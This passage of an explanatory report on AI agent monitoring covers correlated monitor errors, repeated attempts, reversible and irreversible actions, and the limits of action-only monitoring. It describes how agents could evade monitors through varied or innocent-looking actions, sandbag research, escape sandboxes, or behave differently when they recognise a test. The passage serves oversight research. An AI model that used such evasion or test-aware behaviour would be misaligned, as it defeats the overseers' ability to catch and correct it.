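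Adding monitors also helps less when they make the same mistakes. Three monitors that each miss 10% of cases would together miss only 0.1% if their errors were independent, but up to 10% if they missed the same cases. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by giving five small models two styles of prompt each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

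The number of attempts matters too. If agents make seven separate attempts at a harm that needs only one act, the chance that at least one gets past the monitor is 52%, again assuming independence. A shared blind spot would partly help the defender here, since similar attempts would tend to fail together. But agents that varied their methods would be more likely to find one the monitor misses.

Whether anyone can undo an action matters as much as the number of actions. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on AI policy, classes financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. A monitor that reads the logs an hour later can still be useful for reversible actions. It has to check irreversible actions before the agent takes them, so every false alarm also delays legitimate work.

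### Whether watching actions will be enough

Aonzo and colleagues do not claim that AI agents are malware, but they expect monitoring agents to resemble malware detection, which they call "perpetually contested". They argue that as monitoring improves, agents may shift from obvious violations to actions with an innocent explanation. Their evidence is mainly the history of malware, with some early experiments on AI models.

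The malware contest continues partly because people keep making money from new malware. An AI developer faces no such opponent in its own agents unless training creates one. Aonzo and colleagues recognise this, and warn that evasion becomes plausible when an agent works over several steps, can investigate its surroundings, and is under some pressure to appear safe. Most current agents meet the first two conditions, so the strength of the comparison depends largely on the third. The malware record may overstate the risk if developers keep monitors out of training, but it may be about right if they reward agents for producing no alerts.

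The specialists interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether monitoring an agent's actions, with safeguards such as blocking and undoing them, would be enough to prevent harm. Taylor's summary calls action-only monitoring a "floor" that is not enough by itself. This kind of monitoring works best where a harmful action is obviously incriminating.

Many harmful actions look like legitimate ones. Aonzo and colleagues note that uploading files to a cloud folder could be theft or a backup, and that an agent could do harm by approving a transaction or suppressing an alert. A monitor that sees only the action may have no way to tell whether it is harmful, however capable the monitor becomes. In AISI's sandbox tests, watching actions worked better against complex escapes, because those escapes left more evidence.

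Being able to block actions strengthens the case for monitoring them, because a developer can make the agent try something else without being sure that the blocked action was harmful. Blocking helps less when an agent deliberately does poor research, because no single action looks suspicious enough to block.

The disagreement affects what a developer needs to know before releasing an agent. If monitoring actions is enough, a developer could release an agent whose motives it does not fully understand and rely on catching misbehaviour. If not, UK AISI notes, the developer would need stronger evidence of alignment before release. Interviewees also disagreed about how much the usual alignment tests can show, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.
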